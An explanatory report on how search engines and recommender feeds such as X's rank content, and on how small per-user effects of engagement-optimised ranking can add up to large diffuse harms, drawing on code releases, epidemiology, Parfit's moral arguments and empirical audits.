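# Safety risks of search and recommender systems whose effects spread across many users

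## How search and recommender systems choose what people see

A search engine takes a query and returns web pages, videos or products in an order meant to put the most useful ones first. A recommender system offers items without a query, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, films on a Netflix home screen or suggested products on Amazon. It picks them using data about the user and other users. Both are ranking systems, meaning that they choose and order items for a user, and both exist because there is far more material available than anyone could look through.

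Sources differ somewhat on whether to group search engines with recommender systems. In its position statement *Recommender systems and algorithms*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, counts search engines among the services that run on recommender algorithms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates the two in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, because a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, while the search term limits search results fairly tightly. He also explains why order alone matters. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so low-ranked posts often went unseen.

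Early Facebook and Twitter feeds showed users posts from the accounts they subscribed to, rather than posts chosen by prediction. Resharing then let a post travel from one person's followers to the next, and Twitter worked almost entirely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok's For You page shows videos that a program predicts the user will respond to, and whom the user follows matters little. In 2023, Narayanan wrote that Instagram and Facebook were moving the same way.

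### One post's path through X's feed

Unlike most large platforms, X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its feed, first in 2023 and again in September 2025. It released a rewritten version in January 2026, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced one example through the September 2025 code, a paying subscriber's reply on its way to a viewer who does not follow them.

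When the viewer opens the For You timeline, X's servers first gather about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows ("in-network") and some from accounts the viewer does not ("out-of-network"). The reply is out-of-network and enters the pool through a component that merges about 35 sources of such posts.

Finding promising posts by strangers is the harder part of retrieval. In the notes to its May 2026 code, X (2026) describes how the rewritten version does this. One neural network turns the viewer's profile and past reactions into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies each number in the viewer's list by the matching number in the post's list, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. A high total indicates that the post resembles what the viewer has responded to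 before.

Filters then remove some of the candidates. In the 2025 code, the reply must be less than 48 hours old, and it must not duplicate another candidate or repeat something the viewer has already seen. The 2026 version also filters out posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the viewer has muted. The system then adds information to each remaining candidate: whether the author pays for a subscription, how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, where X has switched the feature on, labels from Grok, X's large language model.

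A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the viewer is to react to the reply in each of 15 ways, and the system combines these predictions into one score. With the default settings in the code, the system multiplies the score of any reply by 0.75, and does the same for any out-of-network post. This post is both, so it keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its original score. Further filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

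In the last stage, mixing, X combines the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, including advertisements and suggested accounts, which it inserts into the timeline at positions fixed in the code.

### The scoring formula

The score in the middle of this pipeline is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of reaction *i* × predicted probability of reaction *i*)

In the 2026 version, the reactions are liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering over the post ("dwell"), following the author, marking the post as not interesting, and blocking, muting or reporting. X gives positive weights to reactions such as likes and reposts, and negative weights, which lower a post's ranking, to blocks, mutes and reports.

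Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. For post A, the model predicts an 8% chance of a like, 0.2% of a reply and 0.01% of a report, so its score is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.09. For post B, the predictions are 4%, 1% and 0.02%, so its score is 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.12. Post B ranks first although the viewer is only half as likely to like it. If the company lowers the weight of a reply from 10 to 3, the scores become 0.076 for A and 0.05 for B, and the order flips even though neither the users nor the model's predictions have changed. The multipliers can also flip the order. With the original weights, if B were a reply by a stranger, the factor of 0.5625 would cut its score from 0.12 to about 0.07 and put it behind A.

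Models learn the probabilities from records of how users reacted to earlier posts, while the company chooses the weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan explains that Twitter stored the weights apart from the code because they needed frequent adjustment. Twitter published them separately in 2023, which he believed was a first for a major platform. The September 2025 code defines 30 weights, all zero by default, and X supplies the real values when the system runs.

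Most large platforms use the same basic method but score different kinds of engagement. As Narayanan described it in 2023, Facebook ranked posts by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube predicted watch time instead of a set of probabilities. It ranked videos by how long it expected the user to watch them, counting a video the user did not click on as zero minutes.

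### Engagement, downranking and the A/B test

These reactions are all forms of engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes the central role of engagement in ranking to a measurement problem. A company may care about advertising revenue, whether people come back next month, or civic goals, but it cannot measure how much a single post contributes to any of these. Engagement can be recorded immediately for every item, and even scrolling past a post without stopping provides data. Services differ in what they maximise. eSafety lists likes and comments, further queries, time on the platform and how well the recommendations meet users' needs, alone or in combination.

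Downranking means showing an item lower or to fewer people without removing it. It is also called demotion, and users who suspect it has happened to them call it shadowbanning. In a system that sorts by score, the operator can downrank an item by multiplying its score by a number below one, as X does with replies. The effect on a post's audience is hard to foresee, because people who never see the post cannot pass it on. Narayanan illustrates this by simulating a network in which users reshare what they see with a certain probability. When he lowered the chance of seeing a post by 10%, its reach hardly changed. When he lowered it by 20%, the reach fell tenfold and the post got no further than the poster's immediate network. He uses the simulation to show that a small adjustment can have a drastic effect, and attaches no importance to the exact figures because the model is simplified.

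A ranking system's code also does not show how much a setting changes a post's reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute article on that release, this does not mean that subscribers' audience grew two- to fourfold, because the change in reach depends on the user, the post and how users react to what they then see. A company measures the change by running an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a changed version of the system and compares them with the rest. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms routinely run these tests but that outside researchers have only restricted access to the results. X's code allows settings to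 differ between experiment groups, so two people who open the feed at the same moment may be using different versions of it.

A/B tests are the usual way to establish what a change causes because they assign people to versions at random, but they have a weakness when users influence one another. If the changed version leads some people to post more angrily, or to buy out a product, people in the comparison group also see the angry posts and find the product sold out. Pappalardo and colleagues note that the comparison group then no longer shows what would have happened without the change, so the measured difference may be wrong.

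### What a query changes, and what language models are changing

Search engines use many of the same methods as recommender systems. They also retrieve a pool of candidates before ranking them. Google began with PageRank, which scores a web page by the links that lead to it. X's code uses PageRank to calculate a reputation score for each account from who follows whom.

A search query gives people a basis for judging relevance. If someone types "opening hours city library", another person can judge whether the first result answers the query. A feed has no query, so the system has to infer what the viewer wants, mainly from past engagement.

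Google now places a machine-written answer, the AI Overview, above the search results. The system composes this text for the query, as well as ranking pages that other people wrote. A separate feature, AI Mode, lets the user continue in conversation. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had over one billion. By July, Google had joined the two into a single search experience, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In October, it was merging both with traditional search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five involves voice, images or documents.

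Language models are also becoming part of the ranking itself, where users do not see them. In X's September 2025 code, Grok could attach 13 annotations to a post, including its topic and whether it was spam or of low quality. These fed the filters and the scoring model, though the feature was off by default. For the 2026 version, X adapted its scoring model from an earlier Grok release. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, and it predicts how a user will react to each candidate post from the sequence of their past likes, replies and shares. X says that it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb from the system. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was merging large language models with the systems behind Facebook,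 Instagram, Threads and its advertising.

### How ranking systems differ from other automated decisions

Pappalardo and colleagues write that recommenders are present throughout online platforms and influence most of what people do there, whereas diagnostic software, robotic vision and self-driving cars assist with specific tasks. Surgical robots and lending models also have a narrower reach than recommenders. A surgical robot works on one patient at a time, in a room with staff who can stop it. A lender's model judges one application at a time, and the applicant learns the result.

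One ranking system serves a whole population, so a new weight in its formula can apply to everyone who opens the service that day. By comparison, a hospital that misconfigures its robot affects its own patients. In May 2026, Google CEO Sundar Pichai said that 13 Google products had more than a billion users each, and that five of them had more than three billion. Those five include Google Search and YouTube, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). These are Google's own figures, and the people counted as Search users may not use it every day.

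Each decision also takes very little computation, and the system makes many of them. X considers 1,700 candidate posts per request, so it selects or rejects about 17,000 posts a day for a person who opens it ten times. Google's visual searches alone, which start from an image, number more than 50 billion a month, according to Free Press Journal, or roughly 19,000 every second. A single result usually matters little to the person who gets it, who can scroll on or search again.

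X's model personalises each feed by scoring every candidate post against the viewer's history, so two neighbours may see quite different feeds on the same evening, and neither knows what the other saw. Newspaper readers, by contrast, all see the same front page and can discuss it or complain about the same headline.

Search and recommender systems learn from how users respond to their output. When a viewer lingers on a video, the system can use that behaviour to choose what to show that viewer and others with similar habits. In a note to his article on Twitter's code, Narayanan argues that data matters more than code, because two models that learn from the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two that learn by the same method from different data. Much of a ranking system's behaviour therefore comes from its users and cannot be discovered by reading its code.

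Finally, nobody reviews individual ranking decisions. People write the filters, choose the weights and read the results of A/B tests, and moderators look at some individual posts, but no employee chooses or checks where a post appears in a particular person's feed. In most cases, the viewer does not know that a decision was made.

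## How small effects add up to large harm, and whether that is a safety problem

Engineers usually use the word "safety" for things that can injure or kill people, such as aircraft, medicines and factories. Most mistakes by a ranking system do neither, so Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that media recommendation is not a safety matter.

They borrow a definition from engineering, in which safety means reducing risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. Risk is expected cost, the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 is a risk of $10. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that someone could in principle remedy, such as not knowing how a self-driving car will respond to an obstacle missing from its training data. In that case nobody knows the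 probabilities, so nobody can calculate the expected cost. An unwanted outcome below the severity threshold counts as a nuisance or a lapse in quality rather than a harm.

Varshney and Alemzadeh sort uses of machine learning into three classes. Cyber-physical systems combine software with machinery, as in surgical robots and self-driving cars. In decision sciences, people use a model's output to make decisions about other people, such as those on parole, medical treatment or loans. Data products automate information. Their examples of data products are web advertising, media recommendation and spam filters, and search engines also fit the description.

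They leave data products out of safety for two reasons. First, the harm is delayed and hypothetical. Someone who sees an advertisement for a lower-paid job instead of a better one may end up with a worse life, but only later. Second, there is little uncertainty, because a company can train on billions of data points, run large A/B tests and measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks.

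### One recommendation or a billion

Varshney and Alemzadeh are inconsistent about whether the severity threshold applies to single events or to totals. When setting out their definition, they write that society can measure the costs of both single events and sets of events. A year of recommendations to a whole country is a set of events, and its total cost could exceed the threshold even if no single recommendation does. But when they discuss data products, they weigh one advertisement and one lost email. They also compare annual deaths on the roads with annual deaths in commercial aviation to illustrate how much danger society accepts. Those figures are totals, although each death is severe by itself.

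Harm from a ranking system is better measured as a total across users than per recommendation, because the operator sets weights for every feed at once rather than choosing each recommendation. Assessing the severity of single recommendations alone therefore leaves out the decision a person made, which was the choice of weights.

Delay is a weak reason for excluding a harm from safety. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, mentions a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later without anyone learning the cause, and nobody would exclude radiation from safety engineering for that reason. The objection that the harm is hypothetical is stronger, since a harm that nobody has demonstrated may not exist. But Varshney and Alemzadeh included uncertainty in their definition of safety to cover unexpected harms, so a lack of proof cannot by itself put a product outside that definition.

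Diffuse harm is harm that is large in total but small for each user, rare among users, or borne by a society as a whole. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service has a billion users. If its late-night recommendations keep each user awake for three extra minutes, the total is 50 million hours of lost sleep a night. If they instead cause an eating disorder in one user in 100,000, 10,000 people become seriously ill and the rest notice nothing. Or the service may damage something that people share, such as trust in an election count or a town's immunity to measles. That damage also affects people who have never used the service, because they live under the same government and can catch the same diseases.

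The objection about severity is strong for the lost sleep but doesn't apply to the eating disorders, each of which would pass any reasonable threshold. Nor does the rarity of a harm rule it out, since Varshney and Alemzadeh treat self-driving cars as a safety matter and cite a fatal collision that was the first in over 130 million miles of automated driving. The threshold also fits shared damage badly, because there may be no individual victim whose loss could be compared with it.

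### Exposure times effect: vaccine headlines on Facebook

The basic calculation for diffuse harm is short:

expected harm = people exposed × average effect per person

For a rare and severe harm, the average effect is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. This formula works less well for shared damage, which may not divide into separate effects on individuals.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 study in *Science*. They defined the impact of a piece of content as its exposure combined with its persuasive influence, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. In randomised experiments, thousands of survey participants read headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities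 such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damages people's health, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The researchers used these results and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook from January to March 2021. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users saw the link.

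Facebook had about 233 million US users. The researchers estimated that links which fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Sceptical links that no fact-checker had flagged lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. If one point means that one person in a hundred gives up the intention, the formula gives:

flagged misinformation: 233 million × 0.0005 ≈ 0.12 million people

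unflagged sceptical links: 233 million × 0.0228 ≈ 5.3 million people

Flagged links deterred vaccination more per viewer than unflagged ones, but they had only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. A single *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, had 54.9 million. Its headline implied that the vaccine was responsible, although the cause of death was uncertain according to the article itself. Removing every flagged link would have left about 98% of the estimated combined effect in place. Removing true stories from established newspapers is hardly an option. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes the researchers describing the conflict with free expression as a question "with no straightforward solution".

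These are estimates of intentions, and not everyone who intends to get vaccinated does so. Adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that about 3 million people might otherwise have had the vaccine, a figure Allen calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The experiments tested 130 headlines, and the researchers used a model to estimate the effects of the remaining links. They also gave survey participants a headline to read, whereas a Facebook user who "viewed" the same link may have scrolled past it.

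Another limit is that the study measures the effect of content, not of ranking. Some people who saw the story about the doctor on Facebook would have come across it on television or in a feed sorted by time. The ranking system's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another ranking, and these data do not include that comparison.

### How a small shift changes the extremes

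A small change in an average can produce a much larger proportional change in the number of extreme cases. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Many human traits roughly follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which 68% of people lie within one standard deviation of the average and 0.62% lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above it.

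Suppose that a measure of distress is normally distributed, that people more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average need treatment, and that a ranking system raises everyone's distress by 0.1 standard deviations. Few individuals would notice a shift this small. In men's height, which has a standard deviation of 7 cm, it would be a gain of 7 mm. But the cut-off is now only 2.4 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.82% of people are beyond it. In a population of 100 million, the number of people who need treatment rises by about a third, from 621,000 to about 820,000.

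The number of new cases depends on who is affected. Suppose the average again rises by 0.1, but this time one randomly chosen person in ten gets worse by a full standard deviation and the other nine do not change. The share beyond the cut-off is then 1.23%, or about 606,000 more people, three times the earlier increase. If the system affected only people far below the cut-off, there would be almost no new cases. A company that looks only at the average in its A/B test cannot distinguish these cases, because the average rises by 0.1 in each.

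Epidemiologists have described the same pattern in disease. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished why one person falls ill from why one population has more of an illness than another. In figures he cites on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and therefore 51% of the cases. Mothers of 40 and over had a risk of at least 13 per 1,000 but accounted for 13% of cases. A large number of people at small risk may thus produce more cases than a small number at high risk, in which case treating only the high-risk group misses most of them. Rose calculated from data on heart disease in Framingham, Massachusetts, that lowering the whole distribution of blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

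He also explained why such measures are unpopular. A measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part, since most of them would never have fallen ill. He called this the prevention paradox. A safer feed has the same problem. It might prevent thousands of severe cases, but the typical user would notice only that it was slightly less entertaining.

Twenty years later, Doyle, Furey and Flowers reassessed Rose's argument in a paper also titled *Sick individuals and sick populations*, and judged his central messages still highly relevant. But they do not hold for every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways to reduce smoking, notes that where many cases arise among people at high risk, targeting them can be more efficient than trying to shift everyone. *Combating Disease Mongering* recalls Rose's warning, which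 his readers had tended to forget, that a measure for the whole population exposes everyone to its side effects while few people benefit. Rose's example was a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. A change meant to make ranking safer would likewise expose every user to any rare bad effect it had.

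### What billions of data points leave out

Large samples remove some uncertainty. For example, a company can use an A/B test with millions of users to measure precisely whether a new ranking raises the click rate from 3.0% to 3.1%. But click records don't show whether users were vaccinated, what illnesses they were diagnosed with or how long they slept. Varshney and Alemzadeh criticise machine learning for relying on average losses, and for using abstract measures of error where safety requires quantities such as loss of life. The same criticism applies to average performance over clicks. They define epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that could be obtained, so a company that never measures an outcome remains epistemically uncertain about it, however many clicks it collects.

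Even a company that records a severe outcome could miss a rise in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 users in a million suffer the outcome each month and that a new ranking raises this to 110. In an A/B test with a million people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 or more about half the time. The company would need more than 16 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it launched the new ranking to a billion users, there would be 10,000 more cases every month.

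A/B tests also can't reveal an effect that all the tested versions share. Rose argues that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because the sick would differ from the healthy only in inherited susceptibility. Similarly, if a platform ranks by engagement in every version it tests, those tests can't show how engagement ranking affects people.

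Unusual users pose another problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, and give the example of an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion. When the data include no similar person, a model's prediction depends entirely on its built-in assumptions, so the project had a person examine such cases. A recommender with a billion users also has some whose combination of history and circumstances is rare, and data from other users may not predict their reactions well.

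### Harms too small to notice

This arithmetic assumes that a loss counts even if nobody can feel it. The moral philosopher Parfit agrees, and lists the opposite view among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". In one of his cases, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, intensely thirsty, and each of a thousand people far away has a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice once he is going to get a reasonable drink anyway. If imperceptible effects did not count, nobody would have a reason to add another pint after the first hundred. Yet the men would be far better off if everyone contributed.

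Parfit argues that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. A critic may reply that thirst cannot become less bad without the thirsty man noticing. With 100 pints in the cart, each man gets a tenth of a pint. One more pint makes no difference he can feel, so on the critic's assumption his thirst is still at least as bad as before. The same is true of every later pint up to the thousandth, when each man gets a whole pint. The critic's assumption therefore implies that a man's thirst is at least as bad after a whole pint as after a tenth of one, which is false.

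He makes a similar argument about small chances. If nuclear engineers ignored every component's one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophic failure, there would be a catastrophe fairly soon, because there are many reactors with many components. He admits that this argument is more plausible than the one about imperceptible effects, since someone can reasonably claim that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a small chance is no chance. The case for counting the eating disorders in the invented examples above is therefore stronger than the case for counting the three lost minutes of sleep.

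In Parfit's best-known case, as the New Statesman retells it, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer turns up every victim's pain by one of a thousand steps. No victim can feel what any one torturer adds, but by the end all the victims are in agony.

Philosophers have criticized the reasoning more than the conclusion. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but calls Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable". In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his own claim that one must sometimes judge an act by what a whole group does together, because he had come to believe that doing so is never necessary.

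That retraction matters less for a platform than for the torturers. A company that shows one person thousands of posts a week causes all the small effects on that person itself, so it is responsible for their total without any theory of group responsibility. Where even the total is too small for a user to notice, the company resembles one torturer with an enormous number of victims, and philosophers dispute whether tiny harms to many people can be as seriously wrong as a grave harm to one. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) suggests that in some cases people may even kill someone who would otherwise inflict such tiny harms on a large number of victims. The dispute about tiny harms does not arise when a ranking system severely harms a few users.

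### Benefits, thresholds and noise

The exposure formula also applies to benefits. If a search engine saves each of a billion people one minute a day, it saves nearly 17 million hours a day in total. Anyone who multiplies small harms by a billion has to do the same with small benefits. To decide which of two acts benefits people more, Parfit subtracts the losses that would follow each act from its benefits. But his rule compares possible acts, and the alternative to a feed is usually the same feed with different weights, which would keep most of the benefits. A net total also hides who is harmed, because the time other users save doesn't help a user who falls ill.

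Effects may also not grow in proportion to exposure. The links in the vaccine study had 2.7 billion views among 233 million users, an average of between 11 and 12 per user. A twelfth headline may have no effect on a reader already worried by the first eleven, and a reassuring headline may undo the effect of an alarming one. In Parfit's rescue example, four people standing on a platform provide enough weight to lift a hundred trapped miners to the surface, so a fifth person adds nothing. In other cases, harm begins only past a threshold. A few refused vaccinations may make little difference to a town until immunity falls low enough for an outbreak, and then each further refusal matters a great deal. Multiplying an average effect by the number of people would overstate the harm below that threshold and could badly understate it near the threshold.

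Multiplying a small effect by a large number of users also multiplies the error in the estimate. Suppose a study finds that a feed lowers vaccination intentions by 0.02 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.03, which for 233 million users ranges from 163,000 people put off vaccination to 70,000 persuaded. A larger population makes both figures bigger but doesn't show which is closer to the truth. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that social media's influence on voting is hard to separate from that of traditional media, party politics and economic conditions, and that researchers have lacked the platform data to do better.

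On the other hand, a weak statistical relationship can accompany a large effect. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer. Most smokers do not die of the disease, so smoking is a poor predictor of whether a particular man will. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths in the study were among smokers. Similarly, if time spent on a feed explains 1% of the differences in users' mental health, the feed could still be responsible for many severe cases, but researchers would need other evidence to show that it was.

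## Optimising for engagement instead of what users value

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* notes that social media platforms depend on advertising revenue and therefore want to keep their users entertained. Because platforms cannot measure how much a single post contributes to that goal, they give their ranking systems a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers or users want. In most feeds, the proxy is predicted engagement.

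Likes are a proxy for what users value, and it is easy to mistake them for the goal itself. In an account of its News Feed, Facebook (2021) describes a user called Juan, who often interacts with Saanvi and has engaged more with videos than with photos. The system ranks Saanvi's running video above Wei's photo of a cocker spaniel because it predicts that Juan is more likely to like the video. This only predicts whether Juan will press the like button, which he may do out of politeness. He may also enjoy the photo without pressing the button.

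In an early essay, Vendrov and Nixon argue that clicks, time spent and similar measures are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They give no figure for the correlation, but even a strong one would not make a proxy safe to optimise.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s.

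Ranking by engagement can promote provocative posts as well as valued ones, partly because the system shows people the posts with the highest scores. Suppose that engagement with a post depends equally on how much the viewer values it and how provocative it is, and that these two qualities are independent and normally distributed. Engagement then appears to be a good measure of value, with a correlation of 0.71 across all posts, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the system picks the most engaging of ten candidates, that post is on average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in both value and provocativeness. If it picks from 1,700 candidates, as X does, both figures rise to 2.4. Choosing from the same 1,700 by value alone would give an average of 3.4 for value, with only average provocativeness.

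In this example, selecting more strongly for engagement still gives the viewer more of what they value, though less than they could have had, and makes the feed more provocative as a side effect. The value to the viewer can also start to fall if a quality that attracts engagement is good for them only up to a point.

### What a reply was worth on Twitter

Twitter's 2023 code release included a readme file with a set of weights for different reactions. *What can we learn from Twitters open source algorithm*, an article from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an unofficial guide to the code, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a like,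 and a reply that the author engaged with counted 150 times as much.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1. The model predicts that post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply.

post A: 0.05 × 1 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.077

post B: 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.29

Post B ranks far ahead, even though the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like post A. The formula uses only the probability of a reply, so a reply thanking the author raises the score as much as one insulting them.

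Negative weights can limit the advantage of a post that angers people. helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, puts the 2023 weight of a report at roughly −369, which is 738 times the size of a like's weight. If the model also predicted a 0.03% chance of a report for post B and none for post A, B's score would drop to about 0.07 and A would rank higher. A post that starts arguments without prompting reports would keep its full advantage.

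According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on X's 2026 code, the weights partly compensate for how often people take each action. A rare action needs a large weight to noticeably affect the score, so the ratio of 27 doesn't mean that Twitter considered a reply 27 times as valuable as a like.

These numbers are historical. X left the real values out of its 2025 code, but on 13 August 2026 it published a configuration with working weights, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). thespacelab.tv's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and 20 for copying the post's link. With a reply weighted at ten times a like, post A scores 0.06 and post B 0.12, so B still ranks higher, but with twice A's score instead of nearly four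 times. Social Media Today lists the penalties as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of reactions a post has received, so some users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

These readings of the code come from trade press and bloggers, and the release is incomplete. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's unverified reading of later releases, Mick reports that X strengthened the penalty for "not interested" in four steps, from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and that a like now has a weight of 0.708. He also reports that X labels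 posts that fish for replies and that, according to the label's description, predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of those posts. He could not confirm that X had switched this on. If it has, X is correcting its own proxy for what users value, because people had learned to collect replies for their own sake.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

A company could choose its weights to benefit its users and still harm them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. The paper compares the platform to a host who refills a bowl of chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wanted more chips or hoped someone would take the bowl away.

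In the model, each user has two sets of preferences. The impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item on the screen, while the considered "system 2" looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. After each item, system 1 moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". System 2 can choose to leave only when system 1 doesn't move on. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*, and while it does, each item is worth *v* on average. The user could spend the same time on something else worth *W*.

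A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the considered side is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1−*q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, the considered side has had enough but the impulsive side keeps scrolling, for *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*. Adding the phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

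expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. Session length and expected benefit both increase with *q* when *v* is greater than *W*, but a higher *p* lengthens the session while reducing the benefit. The table uses *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, values chosen here for illustration.

| Content | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
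|---|---|---|
| Starting point: *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest longer: *q* = 0.93, *p* = 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish: *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still: *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

In an A/B test that measures session length, the second and third rows would appear to be equal improvements, although one raises the user's benefit and the other reduces it to almost nothing. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero benefit.

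They also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as an exciting video might. Suppose *q* stays at 0.9 and the value of an item rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. At first, engagement and welfare both grow, as sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12 and the benefit rises from 5 to 9.7. Further optimisation extends sessions to about 24 items, but the benefit falls to zero. A company that tested only the early changes would have good evidence that engagement and welfare rise together.

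The model shows how engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do on any real platform. It also assumes that a user's considered preferences are their real ones, but someone who plans to read about economics and on impulse watches funny videos instead may not regret it.

### An audit of Twitter's timeline

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of what engagement ranking selects and whether users want it. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 adult Twitter users in the United States who used the service at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked timeline would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts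 the participant followed. Participants rated both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author expressed hostility to the participant's political opponents, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological one, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Partisanship and hostility to the other side were each 0.24 standard deviations higher. Readers also felt angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, worse about their political opponents by 0.17, and better about their own side by 0.08. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for the content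 of the tweets.

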